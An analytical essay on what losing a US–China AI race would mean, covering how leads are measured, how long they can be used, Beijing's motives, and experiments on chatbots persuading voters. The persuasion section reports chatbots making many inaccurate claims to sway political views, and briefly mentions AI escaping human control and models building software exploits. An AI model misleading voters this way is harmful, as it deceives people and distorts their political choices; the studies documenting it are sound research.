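# What losing an AI race to a rival state would mean: election manipulation, coercion and other harms to a democracy

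## What it means to lose an AI race

An AI race is a competition between states to build and use artificial intelligence before a rival does. American officials and company leaders often say the United States is in such a race with China, and warn that a democracy must not lose it. They say far less about who would do what to whom after a loss, with which systems, and why the losing side could not stop it.

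Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has made the most sweeping version of the claim. At a Breitbart news event in September 2026, he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI. ChinaTechNews reported both remarks in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He did not explain in either remark how losing the race would lead to such an outcome.

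Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, briefly names one harm of losing the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, but only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese projects. If those projects pulled ahead, he writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). The only example he gives is drones steered by AI.

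The most detailed account is a pair of scenarios in Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026). In the good one, Washington tightens its controls on chip exports and American models run 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the bad one, it does not, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China then gains by adopting AI faster at home, selling it cheaply abroad and strengthening an already capable force of hackers. In the introduction, Chinese companies catch up with America and even overtake it, but in the detailed scenario they never take the lead. The gap in December 2026 is roughly a few months, so the United States is already in the bad scenario as far as models go. The rest of the loss would have to come from adoption, exports and security.

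All of these speakers have something to gain. Seth (2026) reported in June, in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, that Bessent handles both AI policy and economic relations with China. The September warning came ahead of talks with Beijing, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. President Trump has used similar language mainly against people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development. Anthropic asks the government to cut off Chinese access to advanced chips, punish Chinese laboratories for distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) and promote American AI abroad. Each measure would weaken Anthropic's competitors or widen its market. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether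 China closes the gap.

Other companies argued this earlier. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought it the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration. The investor Marc Andreessen made the same case in an essay against AI safety regulation.

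An interest is a reason to check an argument, and it doesn't refute one. Some of the conduct also runs the other way: Anthropic refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, which costs it customers. More telling is that people draw opposite policies from the same premise. Amodei wants a limited slowdown. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, wants none at all. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the premise, arguing that people who think a slower America would hand China the race misread what Beijing can do. (The "missile gap" was a mistaken American belief, around 1960, that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles.)

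Bauschard objects instead that nobody has said what the lead would be in. Different countries could be ahead on benchmark scores, in robotics, in cyber defence and in factory use. On this view, a difference in capability matters if it changes what one side can do to the other. A workable definition of a lead is therefore a difference in AI capability that lets one state do something its rival cannot yet do or counter. Ranking higher on a leaderboard may or may not give a state such a lead.

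### Five races and four fronts

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China. Anthropic counts four fronts, which overlap a good deal with those five races, and warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line.

| What a state could lose | Among the five races | Among the four fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of the most capable models | Innovation | Intelligence |
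| Use by armed forces and intelligence services | National security integration | Part of domestic adoption |
| Use across the economy | Economic integration | Part of domestic adoption |
| Supply of the chips, data centres and models that other countries run on | Global tech stack | Global distribution |
| Political stability while AI disrupts work | Part of economic integration | Resilience |
| Safety, when competitors cut corners | Race to the bottom | No front of its own |

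A state can win one of these races and lose another because they draw on different strengths. Building the best model takes chips, researchers and money, and American companies have more chips and money than anyone. Using that model in an army takes fast procurement and commanders willing to change how they work. Kahl and Mitre think the United States is weak here because its security agencies lack early access to new models and buy slowly, while the Chinese state can direct commercial technology into military use. In manufacturing, China leads the world in installing industrial robots and already runs some factories without human workers. Abroad, American investors favour rich partner countries, while China offers poorer countries subsidised systems that are good enough. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as 80 percent of the world using American technology, a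 standard the United States could fail to meet even if it had the best model.

The race to the bottom, unlike the others, has no winner. Each country skips safety work because it fears the other, and both suffer the resulting accident, misuse or loss of control over an AI system.

Anthropic and its critics disagree about which of these contests matters most. The company puts intelligence first, arguing that better models drive adoption and exports, and that a government could field a new capability in targeting or hacking within weeks. Kahl and Mitre doubt that being first decides much once other states can get similar models. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, goes further, arguing that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to operational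 data and command systems. One of Anthropic's own examples supports Estes. It reports that the Chinese military coordinates swarms of unmanned vehicles with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese firm whose models are not the best in the world. Anthropic also concedes that adopting slightly weaker models quickly could outweigh having less intelligent ones. Chinese developers have reason to try this, since industry constraints and government policy both push them towards other kinds of progress, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

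### Behind, overtaken, or unable to catch up

"Losing" can also refer to three conditions, some much worse than others. A state is behind if its rival can already do things that it can't do yet. It has been overtaken if it is behind but used to be ahead. It is unable to catch up if nothing it can do will close the gap. China has been behind on the best models for years without suffering the fate that Bessent predicts for America, so being behind cannot be enough by itself to cause that fate.

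The alarming claims depend on the third condition. In Thiessen's column, Chris Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril, argues that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but a country that falls behind in AI never catches up, because the leader's better system helps to build its successor and so the leader improves faster.

Brose is right that self-improving AI makes a fixed lag much more dangerous, but self-improvement alone doesn't make the lag longer. Suppose that each country's rate of progress depends only on how good its AI already is. Then the follower passes through every level just as the leader did, only later. If the leader's capability at time $t$ is $C(t)$, the follower's is $C(t-L)$, and the lag $L$ stays the same however explosive the growth. The difference in ability does grow, because for a short lag it is about $L$ times the current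 pace of progress. If progress becomes four times as fast, a three-month lag produces the same difference in ability that a one-year lag did before. To lengthen the lag, the leader needs some further advantage, such as more chips or a way to obstruct the follower. The follower can shorten the lag by copying, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do through distillation.

Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation. A month's lag therefore probably leaves a country further behind than it did in 2025.

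The United States currently has the advantage in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. (Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so their real share is higher.) Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, at 4% of that produced by the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On these figures, China has the most reason to fear never catching up, and that fear could be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work), they might move against Taiwan or the American AI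 effort before the advantage became lasting.

### Where the gap stands in December 2026

Estimates of the gap mostly compare frontier models with open-weight models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leading American ones, such as Claude and GPT, are closed. Customers send requests to the company's service and never hold the model itself, so the company can refuse a request or cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also include the training data and code. It lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's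 Kimi and Zhipu's GLM among the main open-weight families. All four are Chinese.

The strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so analysts often treat the gap between them as the gap between the countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap on December 3 by taking an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 only because a month passed, so any such figure depends heavily on when models are released.

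In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have come out since then, so this estimate may already be too high.

Other estimates are similar. Mahmood told a congressional committee in April that China was generally thought to be about seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about four months between open and closed models, both on a general index and on the length of task that models can finish. These figures come from different tests, so they are not good evidence that the gap is steadily narrowing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns that every benchmark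 belongs to a particular era, so one set of tests cannot fairly rank models from several years. Better evidence of narrowing comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tracked hacking ability specifically. Its report *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

All of these measures leave out models that laboratories keep private. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores earlier in private, which could make the true lag longer. Anthropic says Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models closed. If so, a comparison based only on open weights would make China seem further behind than it is. A lag in months also does not show what the trailing model can do. In another Epoch test, GLM-5.3, a model half a year behind the frontier, built working attacks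 on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. No benchmark covers the remaining rows of the table above, from military use to political stability.

### Which states and which harms

China is the main case because it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories close to the frontier, and because its ruling party already uses AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking. Russia has no comparable laboratories, but Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, reports that it uses American-built AI for drones, cyberattacks and fake news. A democracy can therefore suffer these harms even if its own companies win the race to innovate.

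Concrete descriptions of defeat are rare, but Feith gave one to the House intelligence committee. In his scenario, during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese drones launch from trucks and warehouses beside American nuclear-bomber bases, compromised Chinese equipment in data centres destabilises the power grid across 20 states, and hackers using AI blind the country's missile defences. Only part of this depends on superior AI. The drone attack requires smuggling, and the grid attack requires Chinese hardware in American data centres.

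A rival state with better AI could harm a democracy in several ways, each of which needs its own explanation. The mildest is persuasion, in which the rival uses AI to change how people vote. Election interference combines persuasion with money, leaks and tampering, and can aim to change the result or undermine trust in it. If the rival's companies supplied the chatbots, search tools and feeds that people learn from, it could shape what people know without sending them any propaganda. Better hacking systems could let it steal secrets or shut down power and water. A democracy's businesses and agencies could also become so dependent on the rival's AI that they would struggle to stop using it quickly. The rival could coerce a government or a person by threatening to use any of these capabilities. In a conventional war, superior AI could help one side find targets, direct drones and make decisions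 faster than the other can respond. The gravest possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power for one state to get its way over all others and keep that position, even against countries with nuclear weapons.

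## The steps from a technical lead to actual harm

For any of these harms to count as a cost of losing the AI race, five things have to be true:

1. The rival gains a lead.
2. The rival puts the lead to use before it disappears.
3. The democracy's defences fail.
4. The rival wants to use its advantage against the democracy, and fear of retaliation does not stop it.
5. The result is worse than what the rival could have done without the lead.

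People tend to forget to exclude harm that would happen anyway. China already hacks American companies and government agencies, so only the damage that an AI lead would add counts as harm from losing the race.

Amodei warns that Chinese projects could militarily dominate democracies, but he skips the steps between a technical lead and that result. Bauschard calls this an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. To use drones in a war, which is Amodei's own example, a state has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers, organise the military units and move everything to the war. A better model speeds up only some of that work. Bauschard also objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that Chinese AI will stay under Beijing's control. This objection is weaker, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would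 run that risk and predicts domination only if they avoid it.

A step that an argument leaves out may still be true, and Anthropic has supplied several of the missing steps for hacking. In April 2026 it gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into working attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Harm by this route would not require factories or minerals, but the argument still needs a reason for Beijing to attack and an estimate of how much the model would add to what Chinese hackers can already do.

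### Multiplying the steps

All five steps must hold, so the probability of harm is the product of their probabilities. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance should still consider harm unlikely, at about 33%. If each step has a 50% chance, the probability of harm is about 3%.

This arithmetic is easy to abuse. The right figure for each step is its probability given that all the earlier steps have already happened:

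$$P(\text{harm}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times P(4 \mid 1,2,3) \times P(5 \mid 1,2,3,4)$$

The steps are linked, so multiplying their average probabilities can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose harm requires five steps and two futures are equally likely. In one, AI progress is explosive and each step has a 90% chance. In the other, progress is slow and each step has a 10% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. The correct figure is about 30%, nearly all of it from the explosive future (half of 0.9⁵). Links can also lower the figure, because a democracy that sees itself falling behind will probably spend more on defence.

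Each harm also needs its own calculation, because a rival that could never win a war might still steal a great deal. The chance of suffering at least one harm is higher than the chance of suffering any particular one.

### How long a lead can be used

A new model does nothing to another country until somebody builds it into a working system and uses it. Call the time this takes the fielding time. If the leader gets a capability today, it can start using it after its own fielding time. The laggard gets the capability later, by the length of the lead, and then needs its own fielding time to deploy it or an adequate defence. The leader has the field to itself in between:

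$$\text{exclusive use} = \text{length of lead} + \text{laggard's fielding time} - \text{leader's fielding time}$$

If the answer is negative, the state that is behind fields the capability first. The table applies the rule to leads of three months, about the size of today's gap in general models, and 24 months, the longest lead that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure. The fielding times are made up for illustration.

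| Fielding times | Exclusive use with a 3-month lead | Exclusive use with a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides need 24 months | 3 months | 24 months |
| Leader needs 24 months, laggard 12 | None: the laggard is 9 months earlier | 12 months |
| Leader needs 12 months, laggard 24 | 15 months | 36 months |
| Leader needs 1 month, laggard 12 | 14 months | 35 months |

Slow military adoption of AI doesn't by itself cancel a short technical lead. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three months or so "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI, but if both armies are equally slow, the leader still fields its technology three months earlier. The lead stops mattering when the two fielding times differ by much more than three months, which is likely if both run to years. With the 24-month lead, the leader would still be a year ahead even if it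 took a year longer than its rival to put its technology to use.

The third row shows how slow American procurement, which worries Kahl and Mitre, could multiply a short Chinese lead. The last row is closer to hacking. Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new model within weeks is plausible where the model replaces an older one in software that already works, but much less so where it needs new aircraft. If the attacker fields its model that quickly and the victim takes a year to repair its systems, a three-month lead gives the attacker 14 months. Most of that time comes from slow repairs, so the victim could shorten it a lot without building a better model.

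The time an attacker needs depends on the harm. Copying a ministry's files may take hours, while preparing an invasion takes months at least. Some effects also outlast the lead. The attacker keeps the secrets it stole, and its army can continue to occupy territory after the other state has caught up in AI.

A lead can also vanish early through copying. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or by stealing weights and research secrets. Likewise, if a Chinese company publishes the weights of the world's best model, American agencies can download it that day, and China keeps only any advantage it has in deploying it. China could hold a lead in the models themselves only if its companies kept the weights of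 their best ones private.

### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

The lead described so far has a fixed length. It could become permanent, as Brose fears in Thiessen's column, only if the leader had some advantage besides self-improving AI. Computing power could provide one, according to Anthropic, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. As AI takes over the research, more chips also let the laboratory run more AI researchers. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025) predicted a self-reinforcing cycle of this kind and expected the gap between the United States and China to widen.

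Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in computing power because researchers cannot split every problem into parts and work on them all at once. If the two laboratories start level and neither copies the other, the American one needs 12 ÷ 1.9, or 6.3 months, to get as far as the Chinese one gets in a year. The Chinese laboratory is therefore 5.7 months behind at the end of the first year, and the lag grows by the same amount every year after that.

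No estimate so far shows the US lead growing by half a year annually. According to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy*, people once assumed that the United States was more than a year ahead, and the gap has since shrunk to two or three months. Other estimates of the gap are longer. Distillation, published research and access to foreign chips have presumably reduced the lead about as fast as computing power increased it. This record comes mostly from years when humans did nearly all the research, so it is weaker evidence about the next few years.

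The larger problem for Brose's argument is that the compounding favours the United States. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead with so few chips, its lead would shrink by the same arithmetic. A permanent Chinese lead is possible, but it would require more than self-improving AI. The laboratory would also need methods good enough to cancel a 1.9-fold disadvantage in research speed, or China would need far more chips, or the Americans would have to leave theirs idle. Thiessen uses Brose's argument to oppose any slowdown. Parrack concludes that the United States could slow down, since it could hold back some of its computing power and still match China's pace of research.

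### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the US government is preparing for the wrong contest. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he expects a long, open-ended competition in diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. He writes that many American security officials instead imagine a race to artificial general intelligence that somebody will win within a few years.

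Ding's argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry. They make a country powerful by raising productivity throughout its economy, which takes decades because firms need further inventions and trained people before they benefit. In a South China Morning Post interview, *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States adopted it most widely. On this view, it matters most whether a breakthrough at OpenAI or DeepSeek reaches small firms in Iowa or in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province. Ding's book tests the theory on Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

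China may be worse at putting AI to use than the quality of its models suggests. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding) points to its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, its regulatory obstacles and its shortage of skills. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. Because China's population is much larger, it still had about 150 million users to America's 58 million. Beijing is also trying to close the gap. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a strategy of cheap, open-weight models that other countries will adopt, on the theory that the dominant AI power need not have the strongest model. But chips limit this strategy too. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a shortage of computing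 power makes it harder for China to use AI widely at home and to sell AI services abroad.

Ding's theory is about long-run national power, and there it makes a sudden defeat look unlikely. A democracy that was falling behind would have years to notice. The theory is less useful for understanding hacking or election interference, since an intelligence service can use a new model without waiting for small businesses in Qinghai to adopt it. AI will also probably take less than four decades to spread. Microsoft says that AI is spreading faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, and AI, unlike the dynamo, can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records.

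Anthropic would reply to Ding that a short-term lead in AI affects the long-term competition. It expects better models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in many technologies. Even with faster research, China or America would still have to build factories and train people to use the results, which is slow.

### When rank doesn't matter

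A rival does not always need a lead to do harm. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) objects to judging Chinese AI by how far it trails American AI, because a Chinese system that can run a hacking campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. Remler warns that such rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it narrows. In the Stanford FSI podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker makes a similar point about distillation. A copier may stay six to nine months behind forever, but that gap is less reassuring once the copied models pass certain thresholds of ability.

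A lead in AI gives an advantage when two sides' systems are fighting each other or racing to find the same software flaw. Against a defence that stays the same, such as a hospital that never updates its computers, an attacker's AI only has to be good enough, even if it isn't the best. Some defences could either improve or stay the same. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power, enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker, but that helps only if the owners of power stations and hospitals install the repairs that the defenders recommend. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The aim is to discourage conflict at a time when each side fears that whoever gets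 artificial general intelligence first will keep an overwhelming advantage.

Remler's objection makes Chinese AI look more dangerous and the race look less important. If a harm becomes possible once a model reaches a certain level, a rival six months behind can inflict it six months later. Winning gives the democracy those six months, which help little unless it uses them to fix its vulnerabilities. Remler's recommendations fit this view. One is for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

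### The missile-gap comparison

Vagle thinks that Americans are overestimating China now as they overestimated the Soviet Union around 1960. The earlier scare followed the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. By late 1961, American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and the United States was well ahead. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate in January 2025 that people were calling DeepSeek's new model AI's "Sputnik moment". Self-interest may again be part of the reason for the alarm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat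 that suited them.

One reply is that Soviet missiles were secret, whereas anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, which makes it hard to misjudge their ability badly. But outsiders cannot test the models that Chinese companies keep private, so they could still misjudge those badly.

The comparison works better for quantity. The Soviet Union could build intercontinental missiles, but the United States overestimated how many it would have. Similarly, a Chinese company has built a model close to the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but every estimate of computing power suggests that China doesn't have enough chips to run such models on the American scale.

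Thiessen could answer that the missile gap was a mistake about the present, while the warning about AI is a prediction of what would happen if America slowed down, so counting today's chips can't refute it. But supporting that prediction requires explaining how China would overcome its chip shortage during the slowdown, and Brose doesn't explain this in the argument about self-improvement.

### What Beijing wants

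Everything above concerns what a rival could do. Whether China would do it is harder to establish, and the answer varies with the harm.

American intelligence agencies judge that Beijing aims to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. That aim alone doesn't show an intent to attack. Remler looks for motives in what the Communist Party calls its core interests, which are sovereignty, security and development. Sovereignty includes control of Taiwan, which in Remler's view requires the ability to deter or defeat American intervention. Security includes stopping outsiders from undermining the party's legitimacy, which can mean trying to influence what people in democracies read and say. A 2017 law also gives the party the means to pursue these interests, because it obliges every Chinese organisation and citizen to help with state intelligence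 work. A Chinese AI company therefore has no legal basis for refusing.

In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) sees other motives. Chinese governments have treated science as the way out of poverty, foreign aggression and internal collapse, and the state also wants technology that helps it control a vast, fast-changing society. Bequelin thinks talk of a race hides this history. His account is compatible with Remler's, since a party can want AI both for growth at home and for leverage abroad.

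China's conduct is better evidence of its motives than its doctrine is. It hacks foreign governments and companies, exports surveillance systems and promotes AI rules at the United Nations that put state sovereignty first. This makes it close to certain that China wants to spy on other countries, and very likely that it wants to shape what foreigners say about the Chinese Communist Party. Controlling Taiwan is official policy. None of this is evidence that Beijing wants to govern the United States or Europe, so the most serious scenarios depend on a motive that China has not shown.

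It also isn't clear that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were, at least in public, and that its AI development lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Beijing's handling of chips is another reason for doubt. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reports that none had arrived, because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic suppliers. A government in an all-out sprint would probably have taken the chips, while one preparing for a long contest might not, because it would want a supply that Washington cannot cut off.

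Recent diplomacy is weak evidence of whether the United States or China is racing, because a government can easily agree to talks either way. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the summit produced no binding agreement on AI.

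Intentions can also change, most simply when an old aim becomes less dangerous to pursue. Beijing already wants Taiwan, and the likely losses from a war are part of what holds it back. If AI reduced those losses, China might act very differently without wanting anything new. Intentions also depend on whether leaders take advanced AI seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete evidence of it, so Beijing's present calm is a poor guide to what it would do after a visible breakthrough.

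American policy could encourage Chinese restraint or undermine it. Bessent told reporters that China was willing to have "wholesome discussions" about AI because the United States was ahead, which suggests that an American lead encourages restraint. But Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that a China cornered by technology controls will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Rendall and colleagues write that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that there is a race.

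## How far AI can change people's votes

Warnings about AI persuasion often fail to distinguish between changing a person's attitude, voting intention and vote. An attitude is how strongly someone agrees with a policy or likes a candidate, which researchers usually record on a scale from 0 to 100. A voting intention is how the person says they would vote, and the vote is how they actually do. A chatbot that raises a voter's liking for a candidate from 10 to 14 has changed an attitude, but that voter will almost certainly still choose the other candidate. Because ballots are secret, even the best experiments rely on what people say about their votes.

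### What one conversation does

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average set-up, participants ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive chat. The researchers estimate that a model using every technique they tested would shift agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

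Those figures concern single policies, many of which people had probably thought little about. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's support for candidates in real elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they randomly gave Americans a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 people took part in the American experiment, and support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The largest American shift that Bailey and Torres highlight is 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters (*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

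Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate the chatbot argued for | Extra share intending to vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
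| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

Each of these gaps combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so each chatbot alone had a smaller effect. Compared with before the conversation, the intention to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points and the intention to vote for Trump by 1.4. Americans probably moved least because most already had firm views about Trump. The researchers chose this American analysis after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than their preplanned analysis of candidate preference.

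In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbots that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An election campaign might therefore gain more by getting its sympathisers to vote than by converting opponents. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, so a similar rise in turnout would be surprising.

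Information alone may not be enough to change votes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a neutral chatbot that answered questions about the state's 2024 referendums. People learned more from it than from an ordinary digital voter guide, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted.

Most of the persuasion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted that long, although a direct comparison of the two American groups at that point could not rule out zero effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers, and AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.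 Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore want to hold these conversations close to election day.

### Why more persuasive chatbots get more facts wrong

These chatbots persuade mainly by making many claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral appeals, and facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

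AI models tend to be less accurate when they make more claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all set-ups, models averaged about six claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

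False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to quickly produce many claims runs out of well-supported ones and continues with weaker ones.

People are bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. But people still respond to apparent evidence. In Canada, Lin and colleagues' chatbot raised the intention to vote for Poilievre by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by only 2.5 when told to avoid them. A state that doesn't care about the truth therefore gains little by inventing claims, but it avoids the work of checking them.

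A chatbot can mislead voters even when it is told to stay factual. Lin and colleagues gave their chatbots that instruction, but in all three countries they studied, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, as Vargiu and Nai point out.

### Paid conversations and ordinary life

Almost all of these results come from people paid to have a political conversation. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Real campaigns have to compete for attention, and their effects are much smaller. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact, such as canvassing, had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Citing that analysis, Vargiu and Nai put the effect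 of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds when both had captive audiences. Chatbots can appear several times as persuasive as advertisements if the chatbot has a captive audience and people can ignore the advertisement. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, so a current chatbot might do better.

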